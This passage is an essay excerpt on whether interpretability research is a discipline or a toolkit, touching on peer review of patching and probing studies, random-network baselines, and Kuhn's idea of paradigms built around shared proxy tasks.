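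If interpretability is only a toolkit, editors could send a patching study to an expert in causal inference and a probing study to a statistician. These reviewers would know the common mistakes in their own fields, but might not know about self-repair or the need to compare a result with a random network. Shared proxy tasks could help create a group of reviewers with both kinds of knowledge. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that a paradigm gains its status by solving a few problems that practitioners regard as pressing. If many groups accepted the same tasks as tests of understanding, the pragmatic programme could make interpretability more of a discipline, even though the programme's supporters don't much care whether interpretability is one.
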